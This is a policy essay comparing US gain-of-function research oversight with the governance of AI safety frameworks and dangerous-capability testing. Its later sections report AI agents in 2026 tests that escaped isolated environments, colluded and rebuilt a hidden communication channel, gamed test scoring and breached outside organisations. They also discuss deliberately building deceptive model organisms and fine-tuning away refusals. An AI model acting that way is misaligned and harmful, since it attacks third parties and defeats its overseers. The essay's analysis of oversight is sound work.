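The group clearly did not approve projects automatically. Both projects it approved dated from 2013, before the funding pause, and it approved ePPP work only in proposals that NIH had already funded. But four cases are too few to show how strict the group would have been with more.

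It is also unclear how many proposals should have gone to review. NIH told GAO that it supported roughly 200 to 300 projects a year involving the agents on the DURC list. Most would not have produced an ePPP, so the gap between 200 and four does not prove that NIAID missed any. The framework may also have stopped more research than the table shows, since the table does not include researchers who dropped a risky experiment to avoid the review.

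Published accounts differ on whether the reviewers rejected the ePPP work in the third project or approved it with conditions. GAO reported in 2023 that the reviewers had found the project acceptable with extra precautions, and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an ePPP. The department says the ePPP work was not acceptable as proposed, though its account matches GAO's on what NIH funded.

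HHS did not name the reviewers or publish their qualifications. The group's chair said the secrecy protected members, and officials said staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research. Such threats are a good reason to withhold names, but they do not explain why the department could not describe the members' expertise or how they applied the criteria. GAO asked for both in 2023, and HHS had not provided them by December 2025.

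Some officials at the CDC and the preparedness agency wanted to publish more. They told GAO that agencies could release totals, such as how many proposals they had turned down because of the risk. Food and Drug Administration officials said they did not publish such information because nobody required them to.

### The power to refer, and work outside the system

NIAID had a reason to refer too few proposals. Its staff choose research they think is valuable, and a referral delays that research and may end it. There is no proof that they withheld proposals for this reason, and when NIAID funded the two projects from 2018, it attached conditions that matched the reviewers' recommendations. But nobody outside the funding agency routinely checked the proposals it did not refer, so a mistake could easily have gone unnoticed.

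The framework did not cover privately funded research. White House officials told GAO that they had aimed the 2017 guidance at federally funded research because they understood that the government paid for most ePPP work. They could not say how much was privately funded. The DURC policies did cover some privately funded work. A university that took federal money for the life sciences had to review its work on the 15 listed agents, whoever paid for it, but a company with no federal money did not.

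The US government does not know where all the private laboratories are. GAO recommended in 2009 that a single federal body regularly assess the country's high-containment laboratories, but the White House disagreed. GAO repeated the advice in 2023, warning of a risk from "unknown actors in unknown locations". The government had not acted on it by the end of 2025.

### EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan Institute of Virology

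EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, studied viruses that might pass from animals to people. NIH gave it a grant in 2014 to study bat coronaviruses, and EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The case became famous because of the dispute over where COVID-19 came from. The enforcement record shows what happened when a researcher did not comply with a condition, though it cannot settle that dispute.

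In 2016, NIAID decided that the funding pause did not cover EcoHealth's planned work with hybrid coronaviruses, but it added a condition to the grant. If a hybrid virus grew more than ten times as well as the virus it was based on, the researchers had to stop working with it and tell NIAID immediately. This condition was closer to an AI capability threshold than anything in the DURC or P3CO policies, because it specified a measurable result and what the researchers had to do if they saw it.

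EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of the grant was due in September 2019, but NIH did not receive it until August 2021. In it, EcoHealth reported that mice infected with a hybrid virus became sicker than mice infected with the original one. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth should have reported the finding at once. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018 and that NIH had not objected. It blamed the late report on a problem with NIH's online system.

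The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) concluded that poor monitoring by both NIH and EcoHealth had led to missed opportunities to oversee the research. NIH gave EcoHealth little guidance on the growth condition and did not follow up on the missing report until nearly two years after it was due, a failure that Bloomberg Law's *NIH Negligent in Canceled Wuhan Coronavirus Grant, Watchdog Says* (2023) also highlighted. EcoHealth could not obtain scientific records from Wuhan, and it charged the government $89,171 for costs that the grant did not allow.

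After ignoring a missed deadline for months, NIH terminated EcoHealth's grant in April 2020 without following the proper procedure, amid political anger over the grant's link to Wuhan. The inspector general also criticised NIH for this haste. NIH reinstated the grant that July and immediately suspended it.

HHS imposed the lasting penalties much later. In September 2023 it barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years. In May 2024 it suspended EcoHealth's funding and proposed to debar it, which means excluding it from federal awards for a fixed period. In January 2025, more than five years after the missed deadline, HHS debarred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years.

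NIH had not referred the grant for P3CO review, and people still disagree about whether it should have. NIH officials told GAO that the bat viruses had not been shown to infect humans, so they were not potential pandemic pathogens, and that nobody expected the experiments to make them more virulent or transmissible in people. Critics such as Richard Ebright considered the work gain-of-function research that should have had the extra review. A 2013 study had already shown that one bat coronavirus could infect human cells. That made NIH's first reason less reassuring, although a virus that infects cells in a dish may not be able to spread among people.

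Part of the dispute is about what counts as gain-of-function research. Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, told a House subcommittee in May 2024 that NIH had funded such research in Wuhan in the generic sense of the term, but not the kind that P3CO regulated.

HHS could punish EcoHealth without settling that argument, because it could rely on the late report, the missing records and the grant's own condition on viral growth. A specific duty to stop and report was easier to enforce than a broad definition, but it was of little use while nobody was checking for the report.

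NIH's monitoring problems went beyond this grant. A later audit found that the agency had not received 81 of 109 required annual audit reports from foreign recipients, according to The Washington Times (2023). Money also passed through long chains of organisations, in which the government depends on each recipient to supervise the next. GAO traced one award from the US Agency for International Development to the University of California, Davis, then to EcoHealth, and then to two institutions in Wuhan.

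### The machinery of the 2026 policy

The 2026 policy requires more people to look for dangerous research. Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must decide whether a life-sciences proposal qualifies as either dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research or potential DGOF research, and attest to the answer in writing. A designated official at the institution must certify that the application is accurate.

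If the scientist thinks the work may be covered, an institutional review entity must help analyse its risks and benefits. The entity is a local committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. The funding agency checks the attestations for every proposal it is considering and looks for dangerous work that the applicants missed.

Proposals for potential DGOF research then go to a single independent third-party body that reviews them for the whole government. It should normally make its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 if the review is expedited. If the agency funds the project, the local committee must check at least once a year that the scientist is following the agreed precautions.

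The rules for the review body correct several faults in P3CO. The body may randomly audit up to 25 per cent of negative attestations each year, so it will be able to examine work that nobody referred to it. It must also report publicly every year on its recommendations and provide its members' names, although the U.S. government has not specified whether the names will be public.

The description "independent third-party" is generous, because the funding agencies will set up the body and its members will include government officials. It will be more independent than a committee within NIAID, but it will not be independent of the government that pays for the research.

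The audits could be a strong deterrent or a weak one, because the policy caps them at 25 per cent of attestations but sets no minimum. If the body audited a quarter of attestations at random, a scientist who made one false attestation a year would have about a 68 per cent chance of facing at least one audit in four years. If it audited 2 per cent, the chance would be about 8 per cent. The auditors would also have to recognise the research as dangerous, which could be difficult if the proposal described it vaguely.

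Violators may lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. The government may treat a scientist's violation as the institution's own, so one laboratory could put a whole university's funding at risk. This gives administrators a strong reason to supervise their scientists and to refuse borderline work that the policy allows.

The five-year limit is a modest change, since EcoHealth received a five-year debarment under the older general rules. A faster penalty would be new, but the policy sets no deadline for the funding agency to investigate or impose one. It does give scientists 24 hours to report work that may have become DGOF research.

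### How the False Claims Act would apply

The False Claims Act allows the government to recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. A university that obtained a $1 million grant with a false attestation could owe $3 million or more. Private individuals can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, so a junior researcher who knew an attestation was false would have a financial reason to report it.

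The Act applies only if the false statement is "material", meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay. The 2026 policy requires recipients to confirm in advance that compliance is material. That confirmation would help the government in court but might not be decisive, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that calling a requirement a condition of payment does not automatically make it material.

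The government would also have to prove that the scientist knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. That will be hard in borderline cases because the policy does not define "substantial risk". A scientist who concealed an experiment would be in serious legal trouble, but one who honestly thought a 5 per cent risk was insubstantial would have a good defence.

Another gap is that whistleblowers generally cannot sue state universities under the Act, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the Act does not let private individuals sue states. Yoshihiro Kawaoka and Ralph Baric, two of the best-known researchers in this field, have both worked at state universities.

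Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns institutions that their certifications expose them to significant enforcement risk and advises them to start preparing before agencies issue guidance. Institutions will have to train researchers every year, revise how they manage proposals and awards, and monitor some research that the government does not fund.

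### What happened to the deadlines

| Deadline | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 | Funding agencies create the independent review body |
| 17 November 2026 | Agencies issue guidance, and officials complete a list of foreign entities of concern |
| 16 January 2027 | Institutions set up review entities and appoint the responsible official; agencies add the new terms to awards |

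It is unclear whether the government met the first two deadlines. The law firm Jones Day (2026) published a survey of life-sciences policy on 17 November, the day the guidance was due. Its entry on the July policy mentions neither finished guidance nor a working review body. This omission is weak evidence of a delay, because the entry is short and an agency could have published something the same day.

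A delay would prolong the suspension of potential DGOF research, so scientists with harmless projects would have to keep waiting. It would also force universities to design their procedures without knowing the standards, because their own deadline in January is only 60 days after the guidance deadline.

### Objections to the policy

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argues that the policy defines several categories of research so broadly that shutting them down would leave the country less able to deal with infectious diseases. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect, prevent and treat illness. But he welcomed the policy as a step towards holding other countries to American standards.

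The government's answer is in the policy itself, which allows for medical benefits and does not prohibit international collaboration or the development of essential medical products. This answers the claim that the policy bans vaccine development, but it only partly answers ASM, because research often contributes to a vaccine years later and scientists may be unable to show the connection when they apply for funding.

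The penalties strengthen ASM's objection. If a mistake could cost a university five years of funding, its lawyers may advise against any project that might fall under the definition. The government would then stop more research than it intended, and nobody would record the loss because scientists would never submit the proposals.

Critics of risky virology think this pressure is overdue. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) approves of making the lead scientist responsible. He also likes the separate review for uncertain cases, because no list can anticipate everything biologists will do. His first point is persuasive, since the lead scientist usually knows the most about the experiment. But the scientist also wants the grant, so the system still depends on good audits.

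### Who enforces an AI threshold

Under P3CO, one agency decided whether to refer a proposal and whether to fund it. An AI developer has more control over its own safety framework. It writes the thresholds, tests its models against them, decides whether a model has crossed one and chooses what to do next. It can also change the framework.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were not ready, and under version 3.0 of its safety policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

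A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops and its rivals continue, the most advanced models may soon come from companies that take fewer precautions. But competition is also the most likely reason for a developer to release a model too early, so a promise to pause that lapses when rivals are close will often lapse when the public needs it most.

Anthropic did not violate its policy by changing it, which is the main difference from the biological cases. EcoHealth could dispute what its grant condition meant but could not delete it, because NIH had set it. The US government has also rewritten its rules several times, but the researchers who had to follow those rules could not change them.

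Publishing a framework still puts some pressure on a company to keep its promises. Journalists, employees and customers can compare its conduct with what it pledged, and Anthropic's change attracted attention because the earlier pledge was public. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. But a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

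The EU has a stronger system. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

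These duties still apply when a developer rewrites its framework. They also apply regardless of how the company is funded, because the EU's power comes from controlling access to its market. That power is weaker over a model that a company uses only internally or never offers in Europe. The Commission has had the power to impose fines for only a few months, and a large maximum fine will not deter anyone if it takes five years to impose.

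Illinois has passed an audit law for AI developers. The value of such a law depends on what the auditor measures. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework can find a broken promise, but has nothing to report if the company has withdrawn that promise. The auditor could find much more with a fixed standard and access to the company's test results.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also relies on auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and not legally binding, so a company that ignored an auditor's warning would face embarrassment but no penalty under it.

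| System | Who applies the rule first | Who can check | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3CO | The funding agency | HHS reviewers, if the agency refers the proposal | Refusal or loss of funding |
| 2026 policy | The scientist | The institution, the agency and the review body | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility and False Claims Act liability |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Outsiders, as far as Anthropic lets them | None in the policy; state fines may apply |
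| EU AI Act | The developer | The European Commission | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
| White House accord | The company | An external auditor | None |

### What could replace the funding lever

Conditions on grants do not apply to a company that pays for its own research. To address this, the 2026 policy requires institutions that take federal money to report all their potential DGOF and DGOF research each year, including work that the government does not fund. Boston University's work on a hybrid coronavirus, which the university said it had paid for itself, would have had to go through the new screening. The university would also have had to report the work if it met either definition, but the policy would not have prohibited it.

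Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. Those that don't may find it harder to win federal grants or contracts later, which matters more to a young biotechnology company than to a rich private laboratory. An interagency group will look at options for overseeing privately funded research, including new laws.

Bills in Congress also mostly work through federal funding. According to GAO, one Senate bill from February 2025 would ban federal research grants to institutions that do certain gain-of-function work, and two bills from March 2025 would create an independent board to approve federal funding for high-risk research. The board would fix the problem of an agency judging its own proposals, but neither approach would stop a company from doing the research with its own money.

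Congress could pass a licensing law that prohibits a defined class of experiments, or the training of a defined class of AI models, without a permit, and punishes violations with fines or prison regardless of who funds the work. The government already regulates the possession of certain dangerous pathogens this way through the Federal Select Agent Program. But a criminal law needs a clearer definition than a grant condition does, and the phrases in the DURC, P3CO and 2026 policies are far too vague for a prosecutor to use.

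Governments can also regulate through suppliers. A laboratory that takes no public money still buys synthetic DNA, and most AI developers depend on a few makers of advanced chips or on large cloud companies. A government could require these suppliers to identify their biggest customers and refuse to sell to those without a permit. Supplier rules work well for finding large projects, but they reveal little about what customers do with what they buy, and they become less useful as those products get cheaper.

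Government contracts give officials some influence over AI companies, since many of these companies want to sell to public agencies. But a developer with tens of billions of dollars in private revenue can afford to lose a contract, while a virology laboratory may close without its grant. Legal liability would affect both developers and laboratories if courts made them pay for the harm they caused. Liability works best for moderate accidents. A pandemic could cause far more damage than any company or insurer could pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit would not reflect the full risk.

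The written attestation may be the easiest part of the 2026 policy to adapt. A law could require the head of an AI company to certify to a regulator, before releasing a model, that the company had completed specified tests and disclosed all the results. The law would punish knowingly false certification and reward employees who exposed it. The regulator could punish a lie about the tests without funding the company or agreeing with it about how dangerous the model was.

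Such a law would have to specify the tests and reporting deadlines itself, so that a company could not change them when a result was inconvenient. It would also need a regulator with enough staff to read the certificates and follow up on missing ones. The EcoHealth grant had a clear condition and a deadline, but NIH still took nearly two years to follow up on the report.

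## Whether testing AI for dangerous capabilities is itself gain-of-function research

A law that made AI companies certify their test results would lead to more testing, and some tests create the danger they are meant to detect. A developer may train a copy of a model to hack in order to learn how good the model could become at it, and researchers may build a deceptive model to learn whether supervisors would notice it. Virologists have given a similar reason for making bird flu more transmissible, saying they wanted to know what the virus could turn into before it did so in nature.

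The comparison to gain-of-function research fits only some work on dangerous AI capabilities. Most testing measures abilities that a model already has, and much of the research on deceptive models uses systems too weak to harm anyone. Training a capable model to be more dangerous is a closer match. But the best-known accident of 2026 happened during a test of existing abilities, so a test can be dangerous even if nobody has enhanced the model.

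### How the comparison began

Roberts's *Analogous Risks and Lessons for AI Model Red Teaming* (2024) compares gain-of-function research with red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses and unknown abilities. Roberts, who came from bioethics and health policy, was surprised that governments heavily regulated gain-of-function research but, as far as he knew, had only encouraged red teaming.

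Most gain-of-function research never faced special review, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. Evans and Muldoon (2021) point out that gain-of-function experiments are common. The first special framework, which followed the H5N1 dispute, covered only proposals that might produce H5N1 viruses able to spread between mammals through the air. A fair comparison would therefore be only between a few pathogen experiments and a few AI tests.

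AI safety researchers have had a similar argument in online forums. One suggestion was to define AI gain of function as giving a system abilities that nobody sane would want it to have, such as knowing whether it is being tested or in real use. Someone objected that the biological debate is about particular functions, such as transmissibility, and has never covered bacteria that make insulin. On that view, a definition for AI would need its own list of dangerous functions, which might include finding unknown flaws in software. Biological regulators took the same step when they narrowed "dual use" to DURC.

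The forum discussion also raised a practical problem. Researchers may want an alarm that goes off when a model starts to acquire the abilities it would need to overpower people. They can't be confident that the alarm works until they have tried it on a model with some of those abilities, so someone has to build such a model.

### The dispute over OpenAI's plan

The argument became more concrete in 2023, when OpenAI announced a four-year project on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. One planned step was "deliberately training misaligned models", meaning models that do not behave as their developers intend, to check whether the company's methods detected the worst kinds of misalignment.

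Some people in the forums worried about the AI equivalent of a laboratory leak, in which a model trained to misbehave gets onto the internet and could do more damage there than one whose developers had tried to make it safe. Critics also thought the justification for training such models resembled the one for gain-of-function research. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, in The New Atlantis, says virologists have long argued that enhancing pathogens provides invaluable knowledge for future pandemics, and that other microbiologists and biosecurity experts have disputed this for decades.

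Defenders of the plan answered that a new laboratory virus would probably never exist unless someone made it, whereas they expected misaligned AI to appear even without this research, because companies were racing to build more powerful systems. A few accepted that this argument doesn't justify every experiment. They saw no good reason to train a model to want people to suffer, since such a model is unlikely to arise by accident.

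This distinction is weaker than it seems, because Fouchier and his colleagues also argued that a transmissible bird flu virus might emerge in nature without their work. In both fields, the strength of the argument depends on how likely the danger is to appear on its own and whether the laboratory version resembles it closely enough to be informative.

Other defenders wanted to weigh the risks of each experiment against its benefits. They thought most of this work carried negligible risk, because a typical experiment would involve a weak model outwitting a weak supervisor inside a simulation. They argued that refusing to do it would leave developers with safety methods that nobody had tried on a real case. They conceded that the risks could outweigh the benefits if misaligned AI was very unlikely to arise by default and society was so fragile that a small laboratory accident could cause a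 catastrophe.

P3CO reviewers had to answer a similar question about benefits and risks, but under P3CO the researchers did not make that judgement alone. One defender accepted the need for similar outside oversight, because the people who choose risky work tend to be those who worry least about it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, wrote in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* that this kind of testing was fine for systems that were not dangerous, but he doubted that testers would know when they had moved on to systems that were. He also questioned the benefit, because developers most need to catch misbehaviour they did not anticipate, and a model built to misbehave in a chosen way shows only that they can catch that kind.

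Safe experiments may also be the least informative. If a weak model deceives its supervisor only because researchers trained it to, the result may be poor evidence of whether a strong model would do so without that training. Lipsitch and Inglesby made the same point earlier about viruses adapted to ferrets.

### Measuring what a model can already do

In the simplest kind of test, testers give a finished model a set of tasks and record how many it completes. They may provide tools or try different instructions, but they do not retrain the model. This resembles studying an existing virus. The P3CO framework did not cover such studies if the virus occurred in nature, though AI models do not. If anything enhanced the model, it was the developer's earlier training, so the term "gain-of-function research" would apply to that training, not the test.

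Harmless stand-ins often make tests for dangerous capabilities safer but somewhat less accurate. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a study in which people without expertise tried to write a plan for recovering a virus. Those using an advanced AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with those who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a series of practical steps. A written test is much safer than a practical one but can mislead about what people could do.

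Cybersecurity tests are harder to keep harmless because the model can carry out the attack itself. A test may also produce something dangerous that did not exist before. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a client had asked for a test in which models would exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new ones on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper, but the model would be searching real systems, and an attacker could use any new flaw it found.

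### Fine-tuning a model to find its upper limit

A developer may also want to know what someone could do with a model if they stole it and trained it further. The direct way to find out is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrow set of examples. Suppose the model completes 20 of 100 hacking tasks before fine-tuning and 45 afterwards. The second figure is a better guide to the worst case, but the developer has now created a more dangerous model.

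This most closely matches an experiment that enhances a pathogen, because the researchers intend to increase a harmful ability and produce a file that someone could steal. It also meets the first part of the 2026 policy's test for biological research, which is whether the work "seeks" a dangerous outcome.

The model may already have been able to do some of the 25 extra tasks before fine-tuning. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning can remove the refusals without teaching the model anything new. A virus has no similar trained restraint that an experimenter could remove to make it more transmissible. But the distinction matters little for security, because a thief could use the fine-tuned copy whether or not the ability was new.

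A developer might make the test safer by fine-tuning the model on a related but harmless skill and estimating the dangerous one from the result. The developer could also keep the fine-tuned copy on isolated computers and delete it after the test. These precautions reduce the risk, but an estimate based on a related skill will be less certain, and anyone who reads a published method could repeat it on an open model.

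### Building a flawed model to study

Researchers sometimes call deliberately misaligned systems "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. They might train a model to answer questions dishonestly, or to obey a simulated supervisor until it gets a chance to take control. In a milder version, they train a model to write code with a hidden bug that deletes one particular file. They can see whether their checks catch the bug, and no harm is done if the checks miss it.

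Researchers introduce the flaw intentionally, but CSIS notes that a model can be misaligned or dangerous without being both. The P3CO definition similarly required a virus to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. A misaligned model with weak capabilities is like a lethal virus that cannot spread. If researchers put the same flaw into one of the most capable models, they would combine the two properties, and the comparison with enhancing a pathogen would become reasonable.

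Misbehaviour found in AI testing can also escape the laboratory in a way that has no close biological equivalent. Developers train new models on text and code from the internet, so a published example of clever misbehaviour may end up in a later system's training data. Researchers can limit this by keeping some examples private, but then others cannot check their work.

| Question from the biological rules | Measuring an existing ability | Fine-tuning to find the upper limit | Building a flawed model |
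|---|---|---|---|
| Do the researchers intend or foresee an enhancement? | Usually not | Yes | They intend a flaw, but usually no extra ability |
| Could the result escape? | Yes, if a capable model can reach outside systems | Yes, by theft or the model's own actions | Unlikely with a weak model, possible with a capable one |
| Could a safer test answer the question? | Often, with harmless tasks or simulated targets | Sometimes, with a related harmless skill | Often, with a weak model and a harmless flaw |
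| Closest biological counterpart | Studying an existing virus | Enhancing a pathogen | Studying a harmless stand-in, unless the model is capable |

### What the accidents of 2026 changed

The people who played down the risk of escape in the earlier debates had reasonable grounds. The models were weak and spent nearly all of their training processing fixed data, with no opportunity to act. One writer thought accidents were less likely than in biology because someone would have to install a dangerous component in an AI system on purpose.

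In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face. According to CSIS, OpenAI first said the models had obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

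At the end of July, Anthropic also disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The models in these incidents were among the most capable in the world, so the incidents do not refute the claim that weak models are safe to study. The defenders in 2023 were also talking mainly about the risk of AI seizing control, and a break-in at another company is far less serious than that. But their reply no longer covers tests on the latest models. According to Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote that a smart misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already".

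The accidents also show the limits of requiring precautions only when research enhances a model's capabilities. A rule that covered only fine-tuning and flawed models would have missed a cybersecurity test meant to measure existing skills. In biology, by contrast, a laboratory working with Ebola virus needs the right biosafety level whether or not anyone plans to modify the virus.

By July, an escape was arguably foreseeable. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training worked together to cheat weeks before the attack, after OpenAI accidentally set them impossible tasks. The company discovered the cheating when it caused an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the attack. A biosafety officer who saw the same leak twice would probably have stopped the work.

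An AI escape can be easier to end than a biological one. OpenAI could shut down its own agents, whereas nobody can recall a virus that is spreading between people. This advantage disappears if a model leaves behind working copies of harmful software or if someone steals the model. It may also shrink as models improve. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that people will struggle to securely contain a system far more intelligent than they are.

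Making every test more artificial is not enough to solve the problem. Chan also said that models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated, which makes it hard to tell how they would behave in real use. A model might not detect a more realistic test, but such tests often use real software and networks, which give it more ways to escape. CSIS argues that after the recent failures, safe tests should not try to reproduce sensitive settings perfectly, and that evaluators should publish the limitations of their results.

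### Reviewing tests before they start

Several people have called for more oversight of this work, but most of their proposals would not require tests to be approved in advance. CSIS recommends better containment, network controls, incident reporting and audit logs, and public funding for secure places to run tests. Some evaluators want outside testing to begin while a model is still in training. That would reveal dangerous abilities earlier, but it would not make anyone responsible for deciding whether a particular test was safe to run. Roberts came closer to the idea of advance approval by asking whether gain-of-function research held lessons for safer and better-regulated red teaming.

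The main argument against prior review is that stopping a test does not remove the danger. Rejecting an experiment to enhance a virus probably prevents the enhanced virus from existing. But a model already exists before evaluators measure its hacking ability, and if reviewers block the test, its developer may release it knowing less about what it can do. A review rule that applied to tests but not to training could therefore make the public less safe.

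Delay would have the same effect. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. They also depend on companies to give them access voluntarily. Under the 2026 policy, reviewers of biological research normally have 90 days to make a recommendation. An AI model could have been on sale for months by then.

These objections are much weaker for tests that make a model more dangerous. Refusing to let a developer fine-tune its best model for hacking, or build a deceptive version of a highly capable model, prevents a more dangerous model from existing, just as refusing a virus experiment prevents a more dangerous virus. Reviewers could concentrate on those projects and ask why a weaker model or a harmless skill would not do, while routine measurements went ahead under a fixed containment standard. Developers would need to meet that standard before evaluators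 received the model, so that paperwork did not use up the few days available for testing.

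## Whether rules for experiments can be carried over to AI models

People who consider the biological rules a poor template for AI rely on four premises:

- The rules were vague.
- The government enforced them weakly.
- Both faults came from features that AI development shares.
- AI regulators have better models to copy.

The record of the DURC and P3CO policies largely supports the complaints about vagueness and enforcement, but those faults alone do not make the policies a poor template. If the faults came from the way the United States funds science, similar rules might work better for AI companies, which raise their money elsewhere. The policies may also still be the best template available if every alternative has worse faults.

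The claim about shared features is also hard to reconcile with the claim that better regulatory models exist. If the rules were vague because nobody can predict what risky research will produce, a better system would have to solve that problem or leave unpredictable research unregulated. The Federal Select Agent Program, a licensing system for dangerous pathogens that AI policy researchers have studied as a possible precedent, mostly does the latter.

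### Experiments with an aim and models without one

A grant proposal usually names a virus, a change to it and a research question, so reviewers can ask what the work is likely to produce. A company that trains a general-purpose model wants it to become better at almost everything, and its skill with viruses or software flaws improves too. The 2026 policy prohibits federal funding for research that "seeks" a dangerous outcome. A similar rule for AI would cover a project to train a model to design more transmissible viruses, but not a general model that learned the same skill from scientific papers.

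The biological rules are also harder to apply to AI because a decision about a model covers much more than a decision about an experiment. Reviewers who approve an experiment know who will do it and where. A released model may answer questions from millions of people, and reviewers would have to consider what all of them might do with it.

An AI team has little difficulty describing the result it expects in a proposal when the project has a narrow aim, such as fine-tuning a chatbot for hacking.

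### Samples and weights

Rules that depend on counting and locking up samples are harder to apply to AI models than to pathogens. Laboratories protect pathogens by locking freezers and keeping inventories of vials. A model's weights are a computer file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, and an inventory would show nothing missing. Biologists have a milder version of this problem, because a thief could grow a large stock from a small sample. But keeping a pathogen alive takes skill, whereas a copied file works as well as the original if the thief has computers powerful enough to run it.

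Rules about who may use something dangerous are easier to apply to an AI model than to a virus, as long as the developer keeps the model's weights on its own computers. The developer can turn users away or withdraw the model within hours, while a laboratory cannot control a virus after mailing it to a colleague. Publishing the weights is more like publishing the full methods of the H5N1 ferret studies than like sending out a sample, and much of the argument about those papers would apply to it.

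### Grants and private money

The DURC and P3CO policies would be much harder to apply to the largest AI companies, which do not depend on research grants.

On the other hand, a regulator would have fewer organisations to watch. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 counts 230 registered organisations and 196 inspections. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, so a regulator could keep several inspectors permanently at each. But these companies are also richer than most laboratories and could hire away the best inspectors. A regulator that suspended a popular model would also face complaints from its users as well as its developer.

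Having only a small number of companies to oversee helps a regulator only with the most advanced models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people may be able to modify it, and a regulator could not inspect them all.

### Indirect benefits and commercial ones

Virologists defend gain-of-function research mainly by pointing to knowledge that may help with vaccines or surveillance years later. AI developers can point to benefits that people already pay for, in fields from medicine to software. P3CO tested whether benefits justified risks, and a general-purpose model has such large and varied benefits that it might seem to pass at almost any level of risk. Reviewers could get a more useful answer by asking what the new model adds beyond the best one already available.

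P3CO's requirement to look for a safer method is easier to apply to AI than to research on more transmissible influenza viruses, where the dangerous trait is the subject of the study. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about enhancing viruses while keeping nearly all of its value to programmers and translators. These refusals may fail, so reviewers would need evidence that people could not easily get around them.

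### Which faults AI would inherit

Enforcement of the rules for experiments was weak largely because policymakers chose to work through grants. An AI regulator would have no grants to rely on and would need a law from the start, so this cause of weak enforcement would not apply to AI.

Another cause does apply to AI, because developers judge their own models much as funding agencies judged proposals they wanted to support. But a law can give that judgement to someone else.

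Vagueness is harder to avoid, because anyone who writes rules for the next AI model has to describe results that nobody has seen yet. American officials used phrases such as "reasonably anticipated" for the same reason. The claim that AI shares the causes of the faults is therefore mostly right about vagueness, though mostly wrong about enforcement.

### How the Federal Select Agent Program works

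The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States. Its first rules followed a bioterrorism scare in the 1990s and covered only transfers between laboratories. After the attacks of 2001, Congress extended the controls to possession. According to the CDC, the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 restricted who could have these agents, and in December 2002 the health and agriculture departments published detailed rules under a second law.

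The list of agents is part of the regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), as amended to August 2026, has 36 entries on the health department's list, including Ebola virus, smallpox virus and ricin. The health department shares another eight with the agriculture department, which also has its own lists for animal and plant diseases. The most dangerous agents are in "Tier 1" and require extra security.

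Suppose a biotechnology company with no federal funding wants to study the bacterium that causes plague, a Tier 1 agent. The company must be registered with the government before it may possess, use or transfer the bacterium. It must appoint a Responsible Official with the authority to make sure everyone follows the rules. The FBI checks the backgrounds of the company, the people who control it, the official and every employee who would have access to the bacterium. The company must also write plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, and inspectors visit before it can start.

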